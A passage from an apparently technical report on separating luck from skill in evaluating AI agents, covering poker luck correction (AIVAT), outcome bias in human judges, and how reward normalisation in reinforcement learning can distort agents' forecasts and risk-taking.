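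Careless programming can also break the pairing. Many simulators take all their random numbers from one list, in order. If A places one more order than B, and the simulator uses a number to decide when the goods arrive, every later number in A's run shifts by one place. A's customers on Tuesday then differ from B's, even though both runs started from the same seed. Programmers can prevent this by keeping separate lists for customers, deliveries and other events, and by tying each number to a particular day.

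Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in a language model's own choices either, so the evaluator still needs to run each agent several times on each shared history.

### Correcting one all-in by hand

Suppose an agent and its opponent have each put $100 into the pot, and neither can bet any more. The agent holds the two black aces and the opponent has the queen and jack of hearts. The cards on the table are the king and seven of hearts, the four of spades and the two of clubs, and one more card will be dealt. The opponent wins with any of the nine remaining hearts, and the agent wins with the other 35 of the 44 unseen cards.

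On average, the agent gets back 35/44 of the $200 pot, or $159.10, for a profit of $59.10. If a heart comes, the agent loses $100, which is $159.10 worse than average. Otherwise, it wins $100, which is $40.90 better than average. Subtracting this luck gives a corrected result of $59.10 in both cases, so the last card no longer adds noise.

For cards that come earlier in a hand, the evaluator has to estimate what each position is worth. The estimated luck of a card is the estimated value of the position after it comes minus the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come. The table applies this rule to the same hand with different estimates.

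| Estimated value after a heart / after any other card | Corrected result after a heart ($) | Corrected result after any other card ($) | Average ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −100 | 100 | 59.1 |
| −100 / 100 (correct) | 59.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| −40 / 60 (poor) | −20.5 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| 100 / −100 (backwards) | −259.1 | 140.9 | 59.1 |

The average score stays correct however bad the luck estimates are. The evaluator uses the true odds to calculate the average of the estimates and subtracts it, so the estimated luck averages zero. In this example, poor estimates still halve the spread of scores, while backwards ones double it. Bad estimates can therefore waste the evaluator's time, but they don't favour either player.

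### How AIVAT corrects a whole hand

In *AIVAT*, Neil Burch and three co-authors extended this idea with an "action-informed value assessment tool" that corrects for every card dealt and for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows.

Good poker players vary their play at random so that opponents can't predict it. Suppose a program bluffs 25% of the time in some position and otherwise checks (passes without betting). The opponent happens to have a strong hand, so the estimated value is −6 after a bluff and −2 after a check, or −3 on average. AIVAT adds 3 to the program's result if it bluffs and subtracts 1 if it checks. These corrections average zero. The −3 stays in the score, so bluffing too often still lowers the program's score.

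AIVAT also uses hands that the known player could have held but didn't. The opponent can't see that player's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so the evaluator can average the result over all the possible hands, weighting each by how likely the known player was to play it that way.

The known player can be the tested agent's opponent. Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to score language models against their own poker program, whose probabilities they knew. Over 5,000 hands, GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100. Averaging over the cards the program could have held reduced this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for the model's luck with the cards and 13.77 for its luck with the program's random choices gave a corrected score of −17.84, so the model was losing to a superhuman program that it had appeared to be beating.

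Burch and his co-authors tested the method on a million hands of no-limit poker. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation of a single result from 25.96 chips to 21.29. The full method reduced it to 8.10, which cuts the number of hands needed about tenfold. The test used a crude simplification of poker to estimate the values, and better estimates reduce the number of hands further. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a thirtyfold reduction. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a median reduction of 54-fold across 15 language-model agents, with a range from 24 to 86.

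The formula for Var(A − B) explains these differences, where A is the result and B is the estimated luck. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows that if their correlation is r, subtracting the best multiple of B from A leaves 1 − r² of A's variance. Cutting the variance tenfold therefore requires a correlation of about 0.95.

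The evaluator has to fix the estimates before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with 10,000 published hands from a six-player match. When they chose estimates that minimised the spread of the results, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, although poker players can only win money from each other. They could also choose estimates that "proved" any given player had won, and others that "proved" the same player had lost. Li and colleagues show that an evaluator may still improve the estimates during a match, provided that each hand affects only the correction of later hands.

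### Two matches against professionals

*DeepStack* (2017) describes a match in which 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against a program of the same name. The program won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, or 48.6 after AIVAT's correction for luck. The correction barely changed the average, but it reduced the standard deviation by 85%, as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would have. This made it possible to judge results against individual opponents. Eleven professionals completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, and the program beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

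The correction mattered more for Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands in 2019 at tables with five professionals. Before the correction, Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8, according to Kim and Sandholm. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports a corrected gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. That gain passes a one-sided test (p = 0.028), but its t-statistic of 1.9 is just short of the usual two-sided threshold, so the evidence is much weaker than DeepStack's.

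Most of the gain in precision came from knowing the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Kim and Sandholm didn't have them, and when they applied an older method that corrects only for the cards, the standard error fell only from 8.8 to 8.5. For the same reason, Brown and Sandholm couldn't apply AIVAT to the human players, since nobody knows how likely a person is to bluff.

### Poker contests between language models

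Nine models played 3,799 hands each in the PokerBattle.ai contest. OpenAI's o3 won $36,691 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's win to consistent play. But with a big blind of $20, o3's lead over Sonnet was 4 big blinds per 100 hands. If results per hand varied as much as in the two-player matches discussed earlier, that lead would have a standard error of at least about 30 big blinds per 100 hands.

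Google's Game Arena held a two-player poker tournament from 2 to 4 February 2026, alongside a new leaderboard. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced both but doesn't mention duplicate deals or luck correction. The title of an interview listed in Big Al's *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (2026) gives the number of hands as 900,000. If ten models had shared these equally, each would have played 180,000, and the standard error would be 3 to 4 big blinds per 100 hands even without luck correction. That is small enough to distinguish models 20 big blinds per 100 hands apart, but not 5.

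The tournament is weaker evidence than the leaderboard. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the earlier chess exhibition was a tournament, while the leaderboard came from over a hundred matches between every pair of models.

Smaller contests can still reveal large differences. In Ohanian's *LLM Poker Arena* (2026), six models played each other in matches of 1,000 hands, and GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands. Over its 5,000 hands, that is more than six standard errors above zero at the same level of noise. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ran 20,000 hands with 17 models, seating ten at a time, so each model played about 11,800 hands. The standard error would then be 12 to 15 big blinds per 100 hands, too large to separate players of similar strength.

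Some newer platforms reduce luck through the way they deal cards. Softmax plays each deck twice, rotating the players' seats for the second play. dev.fun also swaps seats and adjusts the scores for the players' chances of winning. HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) has each agent play the same cards from every seat and counts a match as a draw when the agents' intervals overlap.

Another approach is to have the language models write poker programs. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues ran such programs against each other and averaged the results over several trials. A finished program can play many more hands for the same money than a model that has to reason about each one. But, as with the trading programs described earlier, the result measures how well the model designs a strategy. The same model may also write a good program on one attempt and a bad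 one on the next.

Among these contests, Provost and colleagues' benchmark gives the clearest evidence of how much the correction matters. All figures in the table are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Actual result | Corrected score | Standard error of corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
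| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

Every model in the table lost to the program by more than four standard errors, so they are clearly worse than it, but the order of the top five models is uncertain. Only 6.2 points separate first from fifth, and that gap has a standard error of about 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 14.8 points behind the leader, a convincing gap of almost four standard errors. These standard errors also imply a standard error of about 7 for the difference between the two Opus models. The figure given earlier was twice as large because it treated the wider margins in the paper's summary table as standard errors.

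Li and colleagues combined AIVAT with a rule that lets the evaluator check the score after every hand and stop once it is precise enough. Their agents typically needed only 57 hands to reach a margin of half a big blind per hand, but that is 50 big blinds per 100 hands, far too wide to rank the models above. In resampled records with AIVAT, the rule also gave false positives 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

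### Grading each move against an engine

Backgammon players often use a strong program, called an engine, to grade their games. For each roll, the engine estimates the value of every legal move. If it rates the best move at +0.12 points and the player's choice at +0.07, it records an error of 0.05, regardless of later rolls. A single match contains hundreds of moves, so the average error stabilizes much sooner than the results do.

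Luck correction also relies on a program's estimates, but it starts from the actual result, so mistakes in the estimates average out. Engine grading has no result to correct them. The score measures agreement with the engine, which is a good substitute for skill only when the engine is much stronger than the player. An agent that plays better than the engine would be marked down each time it found a better move. When the agent and the engine disagree, the evaluator can compare their moves by playing the position out many times from each, using the same dice for both.

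Grading decisions by accepted wisdom can be just as misleading as grading them with an engine. Many poker players regard "donk betting" (opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call) as a mistake, but Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus does it far more often than professionals do. A grader who followed that view would have marked Pluribus down for it.

Engines can also penalize an agent for exploiting a weak opponent. Poker engines usually aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which includes regular bluffs. Against someone who never folds, bluffing only loses money, so a good agent stops doing it. The engine may then count each missed bluff as an error.

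Playing against such an engine has the opposite weakness, because some bad habits don't lower an agent's score. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always plays rock breaks even against an opponent that picks at random, but anyone who noticed the habit could beat it every time. Their benchmark also fails to penalize some exploitable habits. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raises before the flop (the first three shared cards) only with its best hands, so an observant opponent can tell when it has one.

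A low-noise score against one opponent precisely measures performance against that opponent only, and it can miss a very large weakness. Slumbot lost only 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to Provost and colleagues' program, but *DeepStack* reports that a search program with access to an earlier Slumbot version's action probabilities won 402 per 100 from that version, over five times what a player loses by folding every hand.

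### What corrections outside games would need

Li and colleagues set out the conditions for a valid correction. The evaluator must know the probabilities of the chance event, given everything known just before it, and must decide whether to correct for that event before seeing its outcome. The value estimates must also be fixed in advance.

A simulated shop can meet these conditions. The evaluator may not be able to calculate the odds of every possible Tuesday, but can pause the simulation on Monday night and draw 100 alternative Tuesdays. Tuesday's luck is the shop's estimated value after the real Tuesday minus its average estimated value after the alternatives. This luck averages zero because the real and alternative Tuesdays come from the same distribution. Earlier runs can provide the estimates of what a shop is worth with a given amount of cash and stock.

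The same method works for a language model's own choices. Its developer can give the model the same prompt 20 more times, estimate the value of each choice, and compare the average with the value of the choice the model acted on. This adds 20 calls per decision, so it is worthwhile only when the rest of the run is expensive.

In a real market, nobody knows the distribution of tomorrow's prices. Subtracting the effect of a portfolio's market exposure resembles luck correction, but the evaluator has to estimate both the exposure and the market's average return, and errors in those estimates can favour one agent over another. Outside markets, an evaluator can sometimes create known odds. A company could toss a coin each week to decide whether an agent or the company's existing system reorders the stock. The difference in average profit would be a fair estimate of the agent's advantage, provided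 one week's orders had little effect on the next week's profit. Sales would still vary, so the company might need many weeks to get a clear answer.

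## How judges mistake luck for skill: experiments and field studies

An evaluator can correct a result for luck only if the odds are known or can be simulated. For many of an AI agent's decisions, the odds are unknown and can't be simulated, so a person or another language model has to read what the agent did and judge whether it was sensible. The judge usually knows the outcome, and experiments show that this knowledge distorts the judgment.

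### What one result is worth

A result deserves some weight when the judge can't see the decision well, and Bayes' rule says how much. Suppose half of all agents win 55% of their bets and the other half win 50%. A judge sees one agent win a single bet. The probability that it is one of the better agents rises from 50% to

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.50) = 52.4%.

After a loss it falls to 47.4%. Even six wins in ten bets raise it to only 54%.

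Results are stronger evidence of whether an agent decided well when good and bad decisions lead to very different success rates. Suppose half of all agents check their sources and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest don't check and succeed 50% of the time. One success raises the probability that an agent checked to 62%, and one failure lowers it to 29%. But if the judge can see in the agent's log that it checked, the probability is 100%, and neither result should change it.

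In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström derived a related rule for pay, called the informativeness principle. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) explains that under this rule, an agent's pay should depend only on signals that carry information about what the agent did. For example, a trader's bonus shouldn't rise just because the whole market did.

The same theory can justify withholding pay from someone who was unlucky. Suppose checking sources takes a worker $3 worth of effort, which the employer can't see. Checking raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the worker only if the bonus for success is at least $10. With that bonus, the employer can be confident that the worker checks. One in five workers who check will still fail and lose the bonus, but if the employer paid it anyway, nobody would have a reason to check. The forum post *Don't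 punish yourself for bad luck* points out that workers also need higher average pay to accept an uncertain income. If the employer could see the effort, it could pay for it directly.

To measure outcome bias, an experimenter tells the judge everything the decision maker knew. The outcome then adds no information about the decision, so any weight the judge gives it is bias.

### Rating decisions after the fact

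Baron and Hershey ran five experiments of this kind. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, the gap averaged 0.70. Seven of the last eight students said outcomes should not affect their ratings, but the ratings of those seven showed the bias too.

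Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

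The bias is clearly real, but part of that gap may come from how people understood the question. Most participants said afterwards that a judge should take the outcome into account, so they may have been rating the whole episode and not just the choice. Only 44 said the outcome shouldn't count, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08). Every group saw an outcome, so the study can't show whether judges were too generous after successes or too harsh after failures.

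Medical cases leave some doubt about what else the physician might have known. Baron and Hershey removed that doubt by using gambles. In one, a man could take $200 or accept an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although the gamble was worth $240 on average. They also rated taking the safe $200 more highly if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

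In their last experiment, outcome bias would favour the worse decision. The participants were 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making. They imagined that another student was choosing card decks for both of them, and that every red card would win each of them $20. An ordinary deck was half red, and a "mystery" deck had an unknown mix. In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. So the student who lost had chosen better than the student who won.

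Even so, after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the other student choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Few mentioned the outcome as a reason. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, some participants openly defended judging by the outcome, and one wrote that a good outcome shows that "the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a lasting trait.

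### Paying for luck

Ratings cost the rater nothing and affect nobody, so they may be a poor guide to how people behave when money is at stake. In Gurdal and colleagues' main experiment, an agent chose between a sure payment and a lottery for another player, the principal. The experimenters settled the lottery by throwing a four-sided die in front of everyone. The principal, who had seen the agent's choice, then split as much as $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a randomly chosen third player.

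Agents who had chosen the lottery received $4.42 more if it won than if it lost, after adjusting for the size of the principal's winnings and the quality of the choice. Agents who had chosen the sure payment received $1.67 more if the lottery would have lost than if it would have won, even though the die had no effect on what the principal won. Principals also paid agents about $0.49 more for each extra dollar of expected value in their choice, so the die changed the pay of agents who chose the sure payment by the same amount as a $3.40 difference in expected value.

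Disappointment alone doesn't explain this, because principals who gave less to the agent gave more to the third player. They also weren't just expressing a mood with money that cost them nothing. When each dollar they gave cost them a dollar of their own, the gap shrank from $1.67 to $0.79 but remained statistically significant.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from everyday situations where they can't see how much effort someone made. The University of Melbourne's summary of the study, *Why Blame?*, gives the example of a risky venture that pays $30 instead of nothing. The venture was probably more promising than it first looked, so an adviser who passed it up may not have studied it carefully. This inference is reasonable for a venture, but it doesn't apply to the roll of a die.

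A judge who compares a choice's payoff with what the alternative would have paid can favour the worse option. Suppose option B pays as many dollars as a die shows. Option A pays $6.50 on a one, and 50 cents less than B on every other roll. A pays $4.00 on average and B only $3.50, and A is at least as likely as B to reach any given amount. Yet B pays more on five rolls out of six, so a judge who rewards whichever choice turned out better will usually reward B. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, designed an experiment to test whether bonuses create an incentive to choose options like B and whether agents anticipate it.

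Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, studied punishment in a dice game. A principal started with one winning number on a six-sided die, and an agent could buy up to four more for 50 cents each. The principal won $6 if a winning number came up. After the roll, the principal could pay to reduce the agent's earnings by up to $4. Principals saw how many numbers the agent had bought, so they learned nothing more about the agent's effort from the roll.

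In a second version, people recruited online set the punishment and had no stake in the roll. In a third, online participants saw one round and guessed how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. The last column of the table is the effect of a lucky roll divided by the effect of buying one more number.

| Judgement | Effect of a lucky roll | Effect of one more number bought | Luck, in numbers bought |
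|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment by the principal | $0.67 less | $0.36 less | 1.9 |
| Punishment by an outsider | $0.28 less | $0.20 less | 1.4 |
| Outsider's guess of the agent's average | 0.16 higher | 0.46 higher | 0.3 |

Bringing in a neutral judge doesn't solve the problem. Outsiders punished less overall, but they gave luck almost as much weight, relative to effort, as the principals did.

Brownback and Kuhn argue that luck affects punishment by changing what people believe about the agent's character, but their figures suggest that most of the effect comes from something else. If outsiders had punished agents only for their supposed habits, a lucky roll would have been worth about a third of a number, not 1.4. This comparison is rough because different people made the guesses and set the punishments.

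### Narrow wins and narrow losses

In field studies, a judge often knows things that the researcher doesn't, so reacting to a result may be reasonable. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying near misses, where the difference between success and failure is almost entirely luck.

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) found that professional American football coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. The version published in 2015 studied basketball instead. *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article about the study Price co-wrote, describes the results from more than 20,000 NBA games.

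Coaches were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, even though teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point are about equally good. The two groups have nearly identical records over the five games before and after. If coaches had treated the score as evidence, their likelihood of changing the line-up would have fallen gradually as the margin improved, rather than jumping between −1 and +1.

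The researchers also looked at the opposing team's free throws. Players take these shots without interference, so a coach has almost no influence over how many go in. Yet if opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, coaches changed strategy more after losses than after wins even when their team had been expected to lose.

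The design shows that coaches respond to luck, but not what they believe about the old line-up, because a coach may make changes to satisfy the owner or the fans. Still, the changes seem to have done harm. BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again* reports the researchers' estimate that hasty adjustments led to about one extra loss per team each season.

In *Replication* (2023), Meier, Flepp and Franck found the pattern again in the NBA, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, although it has weakened over time in some cases.

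In *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (2019), Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page compared football shots that hit the post and went in with shots from similar positions that hit the post and stayed out. The shots differed by only a few centimetres, but scoring improved players' ratings and their treatment by managers. The ratings are weaker evidence that judges mistake luck for skill, because a rater may reasonably count even a lucky goal as a contribution to the match, while a manager choosing a team for the next match has less reason to count it.

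No clear marker separates luck from skill in chief executives' results. Gurdal and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jenter and Kanaan, which found that companies were quicker to remove executives who trailed their industry's average during a downturn than during a boom. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that executives' pay rose with profits that came from luck, such as changes in the oil price. Brownback and Kuhn cite this finding as evidence of outcome bias.

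Other explanations also fit the executive studies. A downturn may expose weaknesses that a boom hides, and a board may expect its chief executive to prepare for changes in the oil price. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that better-governed companies paid their executives less for luck, which suggests that some executives were influencing their own pay rather than being misjudged by their boards. The sports studies are better evidence of outcome bias because they compare nearly identical performances.

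### What helps a judge

The most direct remedy is to hide the result until the judge has rated the decision. Brownback and Kuhn tested this by having some principals set the punishment before they learned the roll. Each extra number the agent had bought then reduced the punishment by $0.57 instead of $0.36, so principals responded 58% more strongly to effort. The difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08), but hiding the roll also prevented luck from directly affecting the punishment.

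Judges rarely hide results from themselves. When principals could choose whether to see the roll before punishing, about 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost 25 cents. Agents understood the value of this information better. When they controlled it, they revealed 85% of lucky rolls and 46% of unlucky ones, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a lucky roll. An AI developer who decides which results reach a judge has the same incentive to reveal the lucky ones, so a third party should control what the judge sees.

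The judge can rate the decision from the record and write the rating down before seeing the result. This is better than hiding the result permanently, which would waste information when the judge can see only part of the decision. The evaluator can then see any later change to the rating and compare it with what Bayes' rule would allow. For the agents that do or don't check their sources, a failure justifies a large change if the log is missing and none if the log is complete.

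Recording the agent's reasons and odds in advance protects against hindsight bias, which is a different error from outcome bias. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how an event had turned out and asked what probability others would have given that outcome without knowing it. Their answers were too high. With a dated forecast, the judge doesn't have to guess what was foreseeable. But the forecast can't be enough to prevent outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's students knew the 8% death rate and still rated the physician's decision lower when the patient died.

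Directing judges' attention to the reasons for a decision may help more than just recording those reasons. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which outcome bias shrank when judges focused on the decision makers' intentions before rating them.

Judging several decisions together also seems to reduce the influence of outcomes. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, where each student rated both versions of a case, 46% of the pairs got equal ratings, partly because students remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Brownback and Kuhn cite a 1995 experiment by Blount in which outcomes mattered less when people could compare one person's intentions with another's. An evaluator could get a similar effect by showing the judge two agents' decisions on the same problem and hiding both results.

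Rating more decisions also helps because errors due to luck tend to cancel out when the decisions are independent. Suppose a judge adds 0.68 points to the rating of every decision that wins and subtracts 0.68 from the rating of every one that loses, which would produce the gap Aiyer and colleagues found for physicians. If an agent makes 100 independent decisions with even odds, the typical error in its average rating is about 0.07. If all 100 decisions depend on the same rise in technology shares, the error stays at 0.68.

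Averaging also fails when the agent's bets are lopsided. The unskilled agent described earlier nearly always wins $1 but has a 1% chance of losing $99. This judge would overrate it by about 0.67 points on average, however many bets it made. The judge therefore needs to see how large the losses could be, not just how often the agent won.

When a language model judges a decision made before its training data ended, that data may include the outcome even if the prompt leaves it out. The evaluator can use more recent decisions, or hide names and dates as in the market replays described earlier.

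Evaluators can also use Baron and Hershey's method to measure a model's outcome bias. They write cases that include everything the agent knew, along with the true odds, and make two copies of each that differ only in the result. The model rates each copy in a separate conversation, so that one rating can't influence the other. The average difference between the ratings is the bias. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, about 155 cases give an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.2 points. The cases should be new, since the model's training data may include the bypass patient and the answer psychologists consider right.

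## What rewarding noisy results does to agents

People who judge an agent by its results can overrate a lucky trade. Training on those results matters more because it changes what the agent does next. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (called a *rollout*), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the variation in a trading agent's scores is luck, but training on those scores doesn't necessarily teach the agent the wrong lessons.

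### Noise that averages out

The usual method is the policy gradient. For each rollout, the algorithm computes S, the small change to the model that would make the same behaviour more likely. It multiplies S by the rollout's reward, R, and changes the model by the average of R × S across rollouts.

Take the familiar bet that wins $1 with 55% probability and otherwise loses $1. Suppose an agent currently accepts it half the time and passes the other half. A single number in the model controls the choice, and S is +0.5 after a bet and −0.5 after a pass. A win therefore pushes the number up by 0.5 and a loss pushes it down by 0.5, while a pass earns nothing and has no effect. The average push is

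0.5 × (0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.025.

A developer who knew the odds could instead give the agent a reward of 0.10 for every bet, win or lose. The average push would be 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5, which is also 0.025.

Learning from results is not in itself outcome bias. Each loss makes the agent less likely to take a good bet again, but wins are more common, and the luck cancels out over many rollouts. The noise still slows learning. The push from a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.025 when the developer rewards the expected profit. It takes about 800 rollouts before the average push is two standard errors above zero.

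A grader that fails 10% of correct rollouts, and never passes a wrong one, is harmless in the same way. It reduces the average reward of every behaviour by 10%, so the agent learns more slowly but in the same direction. Errors that depend on how the agent behaves do more damage. If a grader fails short correct answers more often than long correct ones, extra rollouts only teach the agent to write needlessly long answers.

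### Where bias gets in

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs a group of rollouts on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division can change the direction of the average update, but Sakib proves that the subtraction only scales the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group.

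Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two rollouts forecast 70% and 90%. The reward is the logarithmic score. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.25, and if it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores better by 1.10. On average, the honest 70% forecast scores better by about 0.15. But dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so in a group of two the higher-scoring forecast always gets the same positive normalized reward. The 90% forecast gets it 70% of the time, so the normalized reward is no longer a proper scoring rule, and the agent learns to exaggerate.

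Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in training, as they report in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a minimal model, which could state any probability from 1% to 99%, on invented questions with known odds. With GRPO, it learned to say 99% whenever the true chance was above half and 1% whenever it was below. Its stated probabilities were off by 0.24 on average, compared with less than 0.01 when it was trained with any of three methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. When they trained a small language model to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was nearly the same for every method, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the problem.

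Larger groups don't necessarily help. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that when rollouts are independent, the error from using a small group shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. But all the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so the same luck affects all of them, however many there are. Once most forecasts are above 50%, their scores are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by that spread reduces the penalty for overconfidence most in those cases.

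The same division can teach an agent to risk large losses for small gains. Consider a bet that wins $1 with probability 99% and loses $150 otherwise, for an average loss of $0.51. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four take the bet and four refuse. There is a 96% chance that all four bets win, in which case each rollout that bet scores +0.94 and each that refused scores −0.94. If one bet loses, that rollout scores about −2.5, hardly worse than if it had lost $5. On average, a rollout that bets scores +0.88, so the algorithm makes the bet more likely. Without the division, it would score −0.26 on average.

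Discarding groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails causes a milder distortion. With two rollouts, every group that remains has one success and one failure, so the success always counts as 0.5 above average. It should count as 0.9 above average on a task the agent solves 10% of the time, and 0.1 on a task it solves 90% of the time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. For pass-or-fail rewards, though, the error doesn't change which rollouts of a given task look better. If the algorithm replaces the discarded groups with fresh ones, the agent learns too much from very easy and very hard tasks.

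Keeping only the best rollout and training the model to imitate it is worse. Suppose an agent takes a sure gain of 0.10 in four rollouts and, in four others, takes a gamble that wins 1 with 40% probability and otherwise loses 1. The gamble loses 0.20 on average, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of the four gambles wins, and the model is then trained to imitate a winning gamble. Developers who keep the best of many finished training runs face the same problem as those who pick the best of many agents.

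### Giving every rollout the same luck

If eight rollouts of one task face different tool failures, their rewards differ partly by chance. Sakib tested whether it helps to give all eight the same failures, which is the method of common random numbers applied to training. How much noise this removes depends on the luck share λ, the environment's part of the variance in rewards. The difference between two rollouts' rewards has a variance of

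- 2(σ²(env) + σ²(pol)) when each rollout has its own draws, and
- 2σ²(pol) when they share them.

Sharing therefore cuts this variance by a fraction λ.

Sakib trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with 13 tools. In one set of runs, a quarter of eligible tool calls went wrong, for example by returning an error or outdated information. In the other, the grader marked 10% of correct rollouts as failures. Each run used 19,200 rollouts in groups of eight, with three seeds per design. Under tool faults, the luck share was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 afterwards.

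Grader errors can make luck look like skill within a group. When all eight rollouts are correct, the grader fails some but not all of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸, or 57%. In training, 55.8% of such groups showed false differences. If the grader fails only one of the eight, that rollout scores −2.47 and the others score +0.35. With shared draws, the grader passes or fails all eight together, so these false differences disappear.

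Before most of the training, Sakib registered a criterion for faster learning. The average success rate over six checks during training had to be at least 0.03 higher with shared draws, and it had to be higher for every seed.

| Noise | Final success, shared draws | Final success, separate draws | Difference by seed (points) | Learning-curve difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 66.8% | 61.8% | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 | +0.037 (−0.004 to +0.078) |
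| Grader errors | 89.4% | 88.0% | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 | +0.003 (−0.029 to +0.033) |

Both sets of runs missed the criterion. Under tool faults, the average gain was large enough, but one seed showed a slight loss. The 5.1-point gain in final success under tool faults is encouraging but uncertain, since its t-statistic is only 1.9 and the usual threshold with just three seeds is 4.3 rather than 2.

The grader-error runs also fit the claim that unbiased noise mostly averages out. When the errors were drawn separately, agents whose grader failed a tenth of their correct work ended at 88.0%, compared with 89.9% for agents trained without noise. But repeating one run on different hardware changed its learning-curve score by 0.05, so small differences between these runs mean little.

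Making rewards easier to compare doesn't always make the policy gradient less noisy. In Sakib's counterexample, an agent chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, in groups of eight rollouts, with the same 10% grader error. Sharing the error across each group reduces the variance of reward differences by 9% but multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2.2. When errors are separate, a typical group loses the reward for some of its correct rollouts, and its gradient shrinks a little. When they are shared, one group in ten loses the reward for all of them and has no gradient. Correct rollouts all push the model in the same direction, so the gradient varies more when errors remove all the rewards from some groups than when they remove a few from each.

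In the back-office agent, correct rollouts differed more from each other, and sharing draws did reduce the gradient's variance at all eight stages of training that Sakib measured, by 21–30% for grader errors and 40–63% for tool faults. But the agent learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward, and under tool faults this happened in just over half of the groups with shared draws, compared with about 13% of the others.

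### Rewarding the reasoning

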